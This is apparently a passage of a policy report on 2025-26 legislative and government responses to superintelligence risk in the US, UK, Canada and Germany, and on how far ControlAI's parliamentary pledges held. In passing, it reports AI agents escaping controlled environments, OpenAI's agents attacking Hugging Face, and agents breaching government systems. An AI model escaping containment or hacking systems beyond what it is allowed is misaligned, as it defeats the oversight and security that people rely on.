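Republicans who distrust AI companies have proposed other measures. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025) three weeks before the October statement, so the statement can't have influenced him. The bill, which one Democrat and one Republican cosponsored, would set up a programme in the Department of Energy to evaluate advanced AI. According to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*, the programme would have to assess systems that match or exceed human cognition across most domains and might modify themselves to escape control. This is very close to the definition in Sanders and Casar's first summary, so Hawley and Sanders were worried about much the same kind of system, but Hawley wanted the government to study it before deciding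 what to do.

In the House, Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, joined the Democrat Ted Lieu on the AI Kill Switch Act. On 23 July, days after OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack, Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reported that the bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order leading companies to slow or shut down models the government considers too dangerous. Companies would also have to report incidents and build the technical means to comply. Lieu was the only sitting legislator whom lgonza found among the signatories of the 2023 extinction statement, and sponsoring a bill three years later goes well beyond signing it. The bill's power is also broader than the one in Sobel's amendment, which applied only after a network had been compromised.

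Rep. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, has drafted the most detailed of these proposals. His office's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* opens with rules for developers of frontier models. Large developers would hire licensed outside auditors to judge whether the company's precautions against catastrophe were good enough and whether it followed them. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* considers this stronger than a recent Illinois law but finds nothing in the draft that would make a company follow the auditors' advice.

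| Proposal | Lead sponsors | Main effect | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, September 2025 | Hawley (Republican) | Federal programme evaluates advanced AI | Senate Commerce Committee |
| Data centre moratorium, March 2026 | Sanders (independent) | No new data centres until Congress passes an AI safety law | Senate Commerce Committee |
| AI Kill Switch Act, July 2026 | Lieu (Democrat), Moran (Republican) | Government can order companies to slow or shut down models | Unveiled in the House |
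| Great American Artificial Intelligence Act | Obernolte (Republican) | Transparency and outside audits | Discussion draft |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, September 2026 | Sanders (independent), Casar (Democrat) | Permanent ban, and a pause until a new department sets rules | In committee |

Under any of the three Republican-backed proposals, a company could build superintelligence as long as it dealt with the evaluators or auditors and the government didn't order it to stop. These proposals also have a better chance of attracting votes from both parties. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* reports that in early September, ten House members from both parties urged their leaders to speed up pending AI oversight bills. They cited the incidents in which AI agents had escaped from controlled environments.

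### Trump's position

President Trump opposes a ban and most compulsory rules. In mid-September he said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. On 22 September, the day before the Sanders bill appeared, he told the UN General Assembly that he rejected a "globalist scheme to control" AI and that whoever wins superintelligence wins. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* quotes him as promising to "only encourage superintelligence".

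He was probably referring to AI in general, not the technology that Sanders wants to ban. In the same speech he said that the word "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake, and that American government documents would now call the whole field, including ordinary chatbots, "super intelligence". His remark is therefore weaker evidence that he wants machines no one can control. But the new name creates a practical problem for the campaigns, because their demand depends on voters and legislators distinguishing superintelligence from ordinary AI, and the federal government now uses nearly the same word for both.

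The new vocabulary appears in the title of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump signed on 29 September with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. According to the Associated Press, the companies agreed to police themselves through internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord contains no ban or pause. Trump called it morally binding, but no court can enforce it. An executive order in June had set up a voluntary process for companies to show the government new models before releasing them. Casar had criticised the voluntary approach six days before the signing, saying that letting companies make voluntary commitments based on their own tolerance for risk "is not how this works in any other industry".

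The accord could still weaken the case for the bill. A Republican who is uneasy about AI can now point to auditors and board committees as evidence that the president has acted. But if a signatory visibly broke its promises, the campaigns could argue that voluntary measures had failed.

### The midterms and the route through Congress

A bill in Congress first goes to a committee, whose chair belongs to the majority party and decides whether it gets a hearing. Most bills never leave committee. Hawley's bill and Sanders's data centre bill both went to the Senate Commerce Committee, chaired by Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican who favours light regulation of AI. In the House, members can force a bill out of committee if 218 of them, a majority, sign a discharge petition. Those signatures would be more meaningful than any a campaign has gathered so far, because they lead to a vote.

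The sponsors wanted the bill to be a top priority if Democrats took both houses in the 3 November midterms. They were also thinking about the 2028 presidential election. "Candidates have got to start talking about it now," Sanders said (Wu, 2026, *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban*). Several possible candidates were already publishing plans for AI. The day before the bill appeared, Maryland's governor, Wes Moore, released what the Los Angeles Times described as a plan to regulate AI. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic representative from Arizona, went further and called for a ban.

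Bills expire when a Congress ends, so this one will lapse in early January 2027. Sanders plans to reintroduce it that month. If Democrats had a majority in either house, they would chair its committees, which would make hearings there much more likely.

It would help much less with passing the law. In the Senate, a minority can block most bills by refusing to end debate, a tactic called the filibuster, and ending debate takes 60 of the 100 votes. Democrats and their allies went into the midterms with 47 seats, so they would have needed to gain 13 to reach 60 without Republican help. Congress can pass some tax and spending measures with a simple majority, but not a criminal ban on a technology. The majority could also abolish the filibuster, but then it couldn't use the filibuster itself the next time it was in the minority.

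Trump could veto the bill if it passed both houses, and Congress can override a veto only with a two-thirds vote in each. Until his term ends in January 2029, the ban needs support from either him or many Republicans. This makes cross-party support more important in the United States than in Britain, where a government with a Commons majority can pass a law without any opposition votes. A few Republican sponsors would probably help the American campaign more than dozens of additional progressive Democrats.

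### ControlAI in Washington

ControlAI also briefs members of Congress through its American organisation, but support is harder to win there than in Westminster. British parliamentarians could sign a statement asking ministers to keep a promise, but Trump has made no promise to regulate AI, so Republicans who sign a similar statement are disagreeing with their president.

ControlAI's role in the Sanders bill is unclear now that Ji has corrected his headline about it. The bill and the UK draft both use the unusual term "precursor" and a test based on overthrowing the government, which suggests that the American drafters knew ControlAI's work or had read the same sources. But the bill's computing threshold, charters and new department have no counterpart in the UK draft, so neither text was probably copied from the other.

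### A call for a treaty in Canada

In June 2026 more than 30 Canadian lawmakers called for an international treaty on superintelligence. If they all sit in the federal Parliament, which has 343 MPs and 105 senators, they make up about 7% of it, roughly the share ControlAI had recruited in the UK. The British supporters had asked for domestic regulation rather than a treaty. In Canada the cabinet negotiates and ratifies treaties, so the signatories were asking ministers to do something backbenchers can't do themselves.

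Canada's government has led treaty negotiations before, for the ban on anti-personnel landmines that countries signed in Ottawa in 1997. The United States, Russia and China never joined, but the treaty still did a lot of good because most of the countries that joined stopped using mines and destroyed their stocks. A superintelligence treaty without the United States and China would achieve much less, since the leading developers are in those two countries. Canada could still draft a treaty and gather support for it, which might make it easier for the larger powers to join later.

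### The start in Germany

ControlAI's work in Germany is newer. Members of the Bundestag who sign its German statement support an international prohibition. British supporters agreed to something different, so a combined total for the two countries would be misleading.

German legislators also have less freedom to act alone, because much of the law on AI in Germany comes from the EU's AI Act, and a national ban on developing a type of AI might conflict with it. Their best option is probably to seek an EU ban, since Germany has the most seats in the European Parliament and the largest population counted in Council votes. An EU ban would cover a market that American companies don't want to lose, but a ban on sales alone wouldn't stop them from training a superintelligence in the United States.

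## How the UK government and select committees answered, September to December 2026

On 4 September 2026, four days before Sobel presented his bill, the Labour MP Chi Onwurah wrote to the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, about the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. In the letter, which UK Parliament published, she asked what rules there were for reporting such incidents, how confident the government was that developers tested their systems properly before release, and whether ministers still thought the companies' voluntary commitments were enough. She also raised a concern about Matt Clifford, who wrote the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan and was taking up a global lobbying role.

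Ministers usually answered such questions by pointing to existing rules on how people use AI and to new powers over chatbots in the Crime and Policing Act 2026. A minister did so in May, according to Westminster Brief, when an MP asked about existential risk and called voluntary commitments insufficient. Neither the rules nor the powers would do much about a model still in training. By the end of November the Prime Minister was warning that AI might escape human control, but he still had not promised a law to regulate its developers.

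### September: more calls for a law, and a treaty

*Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), published by the Joint Committee on Human Rights on 14 September, was the first call for legislation after the government turned down Sobel's bill, but it had little to do with superintelligence. The committee of MPs and peers had begun its inquiry in July 2025, held ten hearings and received more than 70 written submissions. It wanted a dedicated AI bill, a new regulator and a ban on the most dangerous uses of AI. Its examples were sexual deepfakes, software that flags workers for discipline without good reason, facial recognition in public places, and the profiling of prisoners in ways that affect Black and minority ethnic people most.

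Unlike the ban in Sobel's bill, a ban on uses would allow a company to train a superintelligence, as long as it didn't put the system to a forbidden use. The committee came closer to the campaigners on who should be responsible. It complained that powerful developers pass liability on to the businesses that deploy their systems, and wanted the law to bind whoever is best able to prevent harm.

After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Darren Jones, a Labour MP and former Cabinet Office minister, sent an open letter about superintelligence to Burnham, UN secretary-general António Guterres and OECD head Mathias Cormann. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* quotes the main passages. Jones wrote that some people were predicting the end of humanity while others saw marketing hype ahead of stock market flotations, and that governments had to step in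 either way. He asked for a new treaty "for the regulated and safe development of superintelligence", which he said was not a ban on innovation or scientific endeavour.

Jones's treaty would therefore set the terms on which countries build superintelligence, while the treaty ControlAI wants would stop them from building it. Russell and Bengio, who see the October 2025 prohibition as a step towards safe superintelligence, might be content with either, but signatories who never want anyone to build it would not be content with Jones's.

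The Cabinet Office replied that Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) was the best funded in the world and worked closely with industry. But AISI can test a new model before release only if the developer agrees. Mondaq reported that Anthropic had recently decided not to submit Claude Mythos 5.1 for this testing. It also reported that the government had rejected an emergency "kill switch".

Narayan's language was more open by 23 September. Liam Byrne, the Labour chair of the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, had written to him about the government's approach to regulation. In his reply, Narayan (2026) denied having sent cabinet colleagues a letter on the subject the week before, and instead enclosed an article he had published in the Times. He called the safety and security of the British people the government's "overriding priority" and said ministers were keeping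 "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". This left more room for a general AI law than the government's preference in July for sector-by-sector rules, but committed him to nothing. Taken literally, his wording also included a ban, which the government had rejected two weeks earlier.

### Ten gaps in the law

Byrne's committee held its first hearing on AI safety on 13 October. According to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic described the safety concerns that had led them to leave. The MPs then put that evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, before questioning AISI and senior officials. The developers said they would not release unsafe models, but the MPs also heard that each company sets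 its own safety thresholds and judges for itself whether it has met them.

The committee agreed its report four weeks later and published it on 18 November. Seven of its eleven members were Labour MPs, so the criticism came largely from the government's own side. One of them, Chris Bloore, had sponsored Sobel's shutdown amendment in the spring.

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) argues that Britain will get the economic benefits of AI only if people trust it. The committee calculates from OECD estimates that AI could make the economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years, and it thinks British firms could sell AI testing and assurance abroad. This was a sensible way to approach a government that had put growth first. But the bottom of the range would be less than a third of £400 billion, and the estimate can't show how much of the gain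 depends on regulation.

The committee identified ten gaps in Britain's safeguards:

1. No definition of which harms and levels of risk are unacceptable.
2. No legal power to get access to models.
3. No independent verification of developers' safety claims.
4. Weak controls on training, testing, internal use and containment.
5. No compulsory safety assessment before release.
6. No compulsory reporting of incidents and near misses.
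7. No power to halt unsafe development or deployment.
8. Weak safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse.
9. Unclear liability, and too few ways for people to get redress.
10. Too little protection for whistleblowers.

The fourth and seventh gaps matter most to anyone worried about superintelligence, because a system could escape its developers' control before they release it. The eighth is mainly about open-weight models, which developers publish in full so that anyone can copy and run them. Chinese companies increasingly release their models this way. A British regulator could punish misuse of such a model in Britain, but it couldn't recall the copies.

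According to SCL, a British society for technology lawyers, the committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill and a new regulator separate from AISI. The regulator could require independent checks of safety claims, pause high-risk training and testing, delay or forbid deployment, and suspend services whose risks nobody can control. Ministers, who answer to Parliament, would decide how much risk is acceptable. AISI would give them technical evidence, and the regulator would enforce the limits. Developers of designated high-risk systems would have to support their safety claims with evidence, and do so again if a system's abilities, safeguards or use changed materially.

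These powers go well beyond Sobel's shutdown amendment. Because they would apply during training, they are closer to the emergency power in ControlAI's draft bill. ControlAI's original plan for Britain was stricter in one respect, because companies would have needed licences before they started. Its UK policy brief proposed a licence for any cloud provider or data centre with computing power above 10^17 operations per second. Between 100 and 250 Nvidia H100 chips could reach that, depending on whether one counts their advertised or practical speed, so the rule would have covered quite small sites.

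The committee's regulator could stop a company from building superintelligence only if ministers had declared the risk unacceptable. It could also let a company go ahead if it found the evidence of safety sufficient. The committee would leave future ministers to make the decision that Sobel wants Parliament to make now.

The committee asked for the bill in the next parliamentary session. According to Mondaq, another King's Speech is not expected before late 2027, so ministers could accept every recommendation and still not introduce the bill for a year. A new regulator would then need time to hire staff and write rules. ControlAI thinks superintelligence could arrive before 2030, in which case the law might come into force only shortly beforehand.

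The MPs gave the government three months to publish its aims for Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20. They wanted the government to name the ministers responsible, set milestones and assess the options for a treaty or convention. They also started collecting evidence for a global convention on AI safety, and insisted that international negotiations must not delay safeguards in Britain.

### Ben Lake's debate on 19 November

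The day after the committee published its report, Ben Lake of Plaid Cymru led a debate in the Commons chamber on the risks of advanced AI. The Backbench Business Committee, which is made up of backbench MPs, had given him the time.

*Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026), published in the Cambrian News, a local paper in Lake's constituency, reported that he planned to ask for binding regulation of the most powerful systems, restrictions on developing "runaway machine intelligence", and British leadership of international cooperation through the G20. Lake cited AI agents that had breached government systems in Australia and the United States. Davies wrote before the debate, so the article doesn't include the final wording of the motion, who else spoke or how the minister replied.

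In December 2025 Lake had spoken of prohibiting superintelligence until scientists agreed that it was safe. A year later his request sounded milder. Davies paraphrased it as a request to "restrict" superintelligence, and the main demand was the one in ControlAI's UK statement. A restriction could still amount to a ban, and Lake may have chosen broader wording to attract MPs who wouldn't vote for one.

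The headline is wrong that this was the first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI. Lake himself had spoken in the AI safety debate of December 2025, which Parallel Parliament's *AI Safety Debate* (2025) places in Westminster Hall. In the article's text, Davies and Lake claim only that this was the first such debate in the Commons chamber, which the December debate doesn't contradict. That claim still needs some qualification, because MPs had considered the shutdown amendment in the chamber in June and heard Sobel's speech there in September, though neither was a full debate devoted to regulating advanced AI. Whether Lake's debate was the first also depends on where one draws the line between advanced AI and AI in general, which MPs had discussed for years.

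### Burnham and the letter from AISI

On Monday 30 November Burnham made his first appearance before the Liaison Committee, a group of select committee chairs who question the Prime Minister. Two days earlier he had spoken to Amodei and to Hassabis, now chair of Google DeepMind, and asked how worried they were about the pace of AI progress and what governments should do.

He also read aloud parts of a letter from AISI, which the government published the same afternoon as *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, the institute's directors, wrote that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that this trend was accelerating. They thought it highly uncertain how far the trend would go, and whether AI might eventually build more capable AI with no human involvement. In the passage that drew most attention, quoted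 in LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*, they said they believed, "though remain highly uncertain", that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them".

*UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) includes some of the letter's evidence. OpenAI had valued its research agents' usage in September at about twice what it paid its researchers, excluding shares, and Anthropic had reported that AI led 26% of its research and development. Both figures are the companies' own, and OpenAI's measures how much work it gave its agents more than how much good research they did.

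De Zoete and Burnikell were less hesitant about the state of safety research. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports their view that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence shows they will be adequate for much more capable systems. This is the stronger part of their case because a reader who doubts that AI will soon improve itself can still accept that nobody has shown how to control such a system. Miotti and Tegmark also start from this point when they argue for a ban. But in the passages Burnham quoted, the directors warned of "significant consequences for harm" and did not predict extinction.

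Burnham was blunter than his advisers, telling the MPs "we're at the tipping point", though he also said that AI could be a major force for good and that he didn't want to leave the wrong impression. He admitted that colleagues had to persuade him to put an AI minister in the cabinet, and said he was now extremely relieved that he had done so. He announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair.

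His main proposal was an international agreement, the Manchester Compact, with four guardrails. In the version in 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, they are:

- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
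- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good, built for purposes such as science and medicine and kept away from bad actors.

Burnham wants leaders to agree the compact at the G20 summit in Manchester, which IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* dates to 27–28 November 2027. He acknowledged that the world couldn't wait until then to act. AISI was to publish proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, and Burnham offered its expertise to other countries.

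The second and third guardrails resemble what Byrne's committee had asked for twelve days earlier. But the committee wanted a regulator to enforce them, while Burnham only asked the companies to be transparent and to let AISI evaluate their models. Governments usually take about two months to answer a select committee, so he may not have wanted to commit himself yet.

His firmer domestic commitments were on cybersecurity. The week before, an attack had forced the Department for Work and Pensions to take some services offline, and Burnham said the attack's speed and nature indicated that the attackers had used AI tools. Investigators had not yet established who was responsible. He promised to pass the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would require essential services and data centres to report serious attacks within 24 hours. The government would add an amendment committing ministers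 to review whether the bill should cover the government's own services. The Budget had also provided £500 million for frontier AI testing, AI-powered cyber defences, and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils. Britain needs better defences against criminals who use AI, but most of these measures would not stop a developer from training a system it couldn't control.

### The campaigners' demands and the official positions

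The campaigners had made four main demands of the government. The two committees went further than ministers on domestic law, but neither adopted ControlAI's proposed ban.

| Demand | What campaigners asked for | Parliamentary committees | Government by 30 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | Formal recognition that superintelligence threatens national and global security | Byrne's committee: frontier AI is outrunning the country's ability to manage its risks | A warning that AI might outrun human control |
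| Domestic law | Binding regulation of the most powerful AI | Both: an AI bill and a new regulator | A cybersecurity bill, but no AI bill |
| Ban | A ban on developing superintelligence | Human rights committee: a ban on the most dangerous uses. Byrne's committee: power to halt particular systems | Refused |
| International agreement | A treaty to prohibit superintelligence | Byrne's committee: an assessment of options for a treaty or convention | The Manchester Compact, on human control |

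Ministers moved furthest on recognising the danger. In January they had told peers that people still disagreed about whether superintelligence was achievable. Ten months later Prime Minister Burnham publicly discussed AI that might improve itself beyond human control. His warning of "significant harm" falls short of formal recognition, but ministers would now find it hard to go back to saying the danger is too speculative to discuss.

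They moved much less on domestic law. Nearly a year after Anneliese Dodds asked for a timetable for an AI bill, Burnham still didn't give one, although binding regulation was the only demand in ControlAI's UK statement.

Burnham's first guardrail could imply a ban on superintelligence, though he may not intend one. If AI must always do what people want and let them step in, then nobody may build a system that humans can't control, which is how Miotti defines superintelligence. But Burnham did not say what should happen if a developer can't show that its next system meets this standard. The campaigners want governments to forbid such a system, but a government could instead accept the developer's assurances and let the developer continue, as the current voluntary arrangements allow.

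The G20 plan most closely matches a specific request. In their September letter, MPs and peers had asked Burnham to pursue a prohibition there. He made a G20 agreement his priority, but proposed shared principles instead. The G20 is a better place to start than the Five Eyes alliance in ControlAI's draft bill because it includes both the United States and China. But it works by consensus, and its leaders' declarations have no legal force. Associated Press (2026) contrasted Burnham's position with Trump's opposition to guardrails. Trump might sign only a very weak compact, and one without the United States would leave out most of the leading developers.

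No public response from ControlAI to the committee reports or Burnham's evidence is available. Its supporters in Parliament kept making their own demands while also backing ordinary regulation. Alongside its account of the human rights report, Mondaq quotes Sobel as saying that no country, including the UK, has an approach to AI law that is "fit for purpose". Lake called for both binding rules and restrictions on runaway AI in the same speech. But if the government introduces the bill that Byrne's committee wants, parliamentarians who signed only ControlAI's UK statement will have everything they asked for, and Sobel will have to persuade them to ask for more.

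## Did the pledges become durable commitments?

By autumn 2026, 125 parliamentarians had signed ControlAI's UK statement, more than 70 MPs and peers had signed the September letter, and 12 MPs had backed the shutdown amendment. Some people backed the letter or the amendment without having signed the statement, so finding out which of the statement's signatories went on to these harder steps requires matching names across the three lists rather than comparing totals.

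### Matching the names

ControlAI's public list of 16 May 2026 includes 44 MPs who signed the statement. Nine of them, about one in five, are among the 12 sponsors named in UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026): Alex Sobel, Chris Bloore, Dawn Butler, Neil Duncan-Jordan, Ben Lake, Brian Leishman, John McDonnell, Sir Desmond Swayne and John Whitby. The other three sponsors, George Freeman, Samantha Niblett and Iqbal Mohamed, are not on the list. Seven of the nine are Labour. None of the five SNP or four Green signatories sponsored the amendment, although opposition MPs had less to lose.

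ControlAI doesn't date the signatures, and Sobel tabled the amendment two months before the date of this copy of the list, so some sponsors may have backed the amendment before they signed the statement.

The signatories of the September letter are harder to match. Four of the five people Stan names are on the May list (McDonnell, Lord Butler of Brockwell, Lord Goldsmith and Baroness Foster), but Floella Benjamin is not. Reporters pick out famous names, so the same proportion may not hold for all the signatories. The number who had signed the statement could be anything from four to all of them. Even if it was all of them, at least a dozen of ControlAI's 93 supporters at Westminster did not sign the letter.

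| Further step | Signatories of the UK statement known to have taken it | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsored the shutdown amendment | 9 | 44 MPs |
| Signed the September letter | At least 4 | 88 MPs and peers |
| Presented a bill for a ban | 1 (Sobel) | 44 MPs |
| Defied the whip over superintelligence | None, as there was no vote | 88 MPs and peers |

McDonnell is the only person on all three lists in these records. At least 20 of the 88 signatories did more than sign, including those who made speeches or asked questions about AI safety, such as Anneliese Dodds, Lord Hunt, Lord Fairfax and Luciana Berger. That is a respectable share for an issue that most of them had probably never considered before 2025, but the campaign's activity in Parliament depends on far fewer people than the 88 who signed.

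Sobel has gone furthest. He wrote in LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) that he had signed both ControlAI's statement and the October 2025 call for a prohibition. He was still arguing then for an AI bill with the AI Security Institute (AISI) as regulator, but over the next nine months he tabled the amendment and introduced a bill for a ban. He also chairs the Joint Committee on Human Rights (LBC, *UK 'ill-euipped' to prevent 'serious human rights threats' of AI*), so the committee's September call for AI legislation and his own bill are not independent signs of concern. He meets this report's definition of a durable commitment because he repeatedly used parliamentary time for a cause that his own party's ministers had rejected.

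In the Lords, two signatories, Baroness Kidron and Lord Clement-Jones, tabled an amendment to find out whether the cyber security bill covered AI products, including chatbots and agents, according to UK Parliament. But Lord Strasburger, who backed a moratorium in January, is not on ControlAI's list. Dodds, Lake and Jo Platt signed a February letter demanding AI regulation after a wave of sexualised AI images, as did Jessica Asato, Darren Paffey and other MPs whom ControlAI doesn't count as supporters (TheyWorkForYou, 2026). Binding regulation appeals to MPs who became interested in AI because of quite different concerns.

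### Leaving the list without changing one's mind

No signatory is known to have withdrawn. This is weak evidence of continued support, because signing hasn't caused anyone much trouble, and an MP who lost interest could stop answering ControlAI's emails without withdrawing.

Politicians can also drop out by losing their seats. Nine days after the Scottish and Welsh elections of May 2026, ControlAI still listed all 25 of its supporters in those parliaments under their old titles, so it had not yet removed anyone who had retired or lost. At least seven of the 44 peers, including Lord Fairfax and Viscount Camrose, held hereditary seats, which a Labour bill introduced in 2024 sought to abolish. They would lose their votes unless they received life peerages. The MPs will not face a general election until 2029 unless the Prime Minister calls one early.

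Promotion to minister would better test a signatory's conviction. Ministers must defend government policy in public or resign, so a signatory who joined Burnham's government would have to stay quiet about a ban or give up the job. No signatory is known to have faced that choice. Kanishka Narayan, Baroness Lloyd and Lord Leong, who answered for the government on AI in 2026, are not on the list of signatories.

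### The comparison with eight other campaigns

ControlAI recruited quickly. To judge how quickly, lgonza compared its UK campaign in May 2026 with eight others, chosen to vary in method, size and political setting. The study compares how many people each campaign signed up, how long that took, how many staff worked on Parliament, and what advantages each had at the start, such as founders with political contacts.

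Members of Torchbearer Community, a group that some ControlAI staff founded and still belong to, wrote the study. ControlAI also commented on a draft. The study ends by recommending ControlAI as one of the most cost-effective places to donate. It invites criticism, though, and includes enough detail for readers to check its conclusions.

The table leaves out two of the eight campaigns, because the Palestine Solidarity Campaign recruited local councillors and Greenpeace recruited voters. The last column shows the number of names divided by the time taken.

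| Campaign | Names | Time | Staff on Parliament | Names per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Big Ask (climate law), 2005 | 412 MPs | 3.5 years | 10–20 | 118 |
| ControlAI, 2024 | 125 parliamentarians | 16 months | About 3 | 94 |
| People's Pledge (EU referendum), 2011 | 87 MPs | 12 months | 3–5 | 87 |
| Zero Hour (climate and nature), 2020 | 246 MPs and peers | 5.5 years | 1–2 | 45 |
| Net Zero Scrutiny Group, 2022 | About 50 signatories | 3 years | 0.5–2 | 17 |
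| Conservative Environment Network, 2010 | 130 MPs at its peak | 15 years | 3–5 | 9 |
| Results UK (international development), 1986 | 375 parliamentarians | 40 years | 6–8 | 9 |

lgonza concludes that ControlAI was among the fastest, and that its 31 names per staff member per year made it one of the most efficient. It did this without a famous early supporter, whereas Boris Johnson signed the People's Pledge within ten days of its launch. The subject was also new to Parliament. Zero Hour, by contrast, started after MPs had already declared a climate emergency.

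ControlAI's lead over Zero Hour depends on who is counted, because its total includes peers and members of the devolved legislatures. ControlAI recruited about 46 MPs in 16 months, or 35 a year. Zero Hour recruited 192 MPs in five and a half years, also 35 a year, with fewer staff. Even when peers and members of the devolved legislatures are included, Zero Hour recruited 45 people a year with one or two staff, or between 22 and 45 per staff member. These figures do not firmly support the study's claim that direct briefings recruit more supporters per staff member than Zero Hour's method.

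The claim that ControlAI reached 8.9% of all parliamentarians has a similar problem. If 125 supporters make up 8.9%, the total is about 1,400, which is roughly the size of the two Houses at Westminster. The study seems to have counted ControlAI's 32 supporters in the devolved legislatures but left those legislatures out of the total. Including them lowers the share to about 7%. Counting only Westminster, ControlAI had 93 supporters out of about 1,400, or about 6.6%. The study compares its 8.9% with the 6.8% of councillors who signed the Palestine Solidarity Campaign's pledge, but on the corrected figures the two campaigns are about level.

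The study also can't show how often fast recruitment leads to a law, because it includes no campaigns that recruited fast and then achieved nothing. All eight are well known and, in the authors' view, relatively successful. Zero Hour's record is discouraging. Its supporters included 192 MPs, more than four times as many as ControlAI's, and they were backing a specific bill, the Climate and Nature Bill. According to Westminster Brief, when the bill came up in 2025 to resume its second reading, an MP called out "object" and the debate was put off until 29 May 2026.

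### Who gets to see ministers

Britain's AI companies were meeting ministers during the same period. lgonza used government disclosures to count AI-related ministerial meetings from the last quarter of 2024 to the end of 2025. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology alone had 314 with the industry, about five a week. Google and its subsidiary DeepMind had 37 of them, more than everyone outside the industry combined.

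The study counts 28 in that last group, but its ratio of 8.7 industry voices to one other implies about 36, so one of the figures is slightly off or counts something different. The imbalance is very large on either figure. As the study acknowledges, this doesn't prove improper influence, because a technology department has to discuss investment, data centres and government contracts with the companies involved. Backbenchers' briefings were more mixed. In June 2026 Lord McNally, a signatory who sits on the Lords communications committee, said that members' briefings "seemed to come from two directions", the first being the tech sector (Parallel Parliament (2026)).

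People also move between government and industry. In a letter published by UK Parliament, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, asked how Matt Clifford could remain chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds high-risk research, while taking a senior role at Anthropic. She was concerned that ARIA learns commercially valuable secrets from the projects it funds. Someone in such a position can speak to ministers without the cold emails that ControlAI relied on.

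The count stops in December 2025, before the companies' message changed. Once chief executives began saying publicly that AI was advancing too fast, they could also use their access to ministers to warn the government. Burnham consulted Amodei and Hassabis in November and planned to speak to Altman next, according to 10 Downing Street.

### When earlier pledges held

The Big Ask, Friends of the Earth's campaign for a climate law, is the case ControlAI would most like to repeat. Friends of the Earth persuaded about 200,000 people to write to their MPs and brought more than 100 organisations into a coalition, lgonza reports. Nearly two-thirds of the Commons (412 MPs) signed a non-binding motion. The signatures mattered because both main parties wanted credit for the law. David Cameron, then the Conservative leader, also demanded a climate bill, so Labour ministers risked looking weaker on the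 environment than their opponents. The parties are not competing in this way over superintelligence, since neither the government nor the Conservative front bench supports a ban.

The Conservative Environment Network fell from more than 130 MPs to 49 in 2024, mostly because the Conservative Party was defeated. The network had about 37% of Conservative MPs at its peak, and its 49 were about 40% of the 121 Conservatives elected in 2024. Its members lost their seats at about the same rate as their colleagues, so lgonza is right to draw a lesson about relying on one party. ControlAI depends less on one party, but 25 of its 44 MPs belong to Labour.

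The Conservative Party's position changed much more than the network's share of its MPs did. In October 2025 the party's leader, Kemi Badenoch, promised to repeal the Climate Change Act, which nearly all Conservative MPs had supported in 2008. But the Act was still in force seventeen years after that vote. A campaign that wants its work to last therefore has good reason to turn support into law while it still has that support.

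The most successful written pledge in modern politics is probably the Taxpayer Protection Pledge, which Grover Norquist's group Americans for Tax Reform has offered to candidates since 1986. Signatories promise voters that they will oppose any increase in income tax rates, and any cut in tax breaks that isn't matched by lower rates. By 2011 nearly every Republican in Congress had signed. For about two decades after 1990, almost no Republican in Congress voted to raise federal income tax. President George H. W. Bush, who had promised "no new taxes", agreed to an increase in 1990 and lost the next election, and Republicans have treated his defeat as a warning ever since.

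This pledge bound its signatories because it specified what they would do, each vote on a tax bill showed whether they had done it, and Norquist's group told voters who had broken it. American parties also choose candidates in primary elections, where an angry minority can end a legislator's career. The group still had to interpret the pledge. In January 2013, 85 House Republicans voted for a law that left top earners paying higher rates, and Norquist decided that this did not break the pledge, because the old tax cuts had expired hours earlier.

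In survey experiments about taxes, the political scientists Michael Tomz and Robert Van Houweling found that voters think worse of politicians who break a signed pledge than of politicians who do the same thing without having signed one. A group led by Robert Thomson checked more than 20,000 election promises in 12 countries and found that parties governing alone keep more of their promises than parties in coalition. Labour has governed alone since 2024, so its failure to introduce binding AI regulation doesn't fit that pattern, though it still has until the next election to do so.

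Signatories can break even a clear pledge once they enter government. Before the 2010 election, Liberal Democrat candidates, including all 57 who became MPs, signed a National Union of Students pledge to vote against any rise in tuition fees. The party then joined a coalition that proposed to triple the maximum fee. Of the 57 MPs, 28 voted for the increase, 21 voted against it and eight did not vote. The party was reduced to eight seats in 2015, partly because voters remembered the broken pledge, but by then it was too late to stop the increase.

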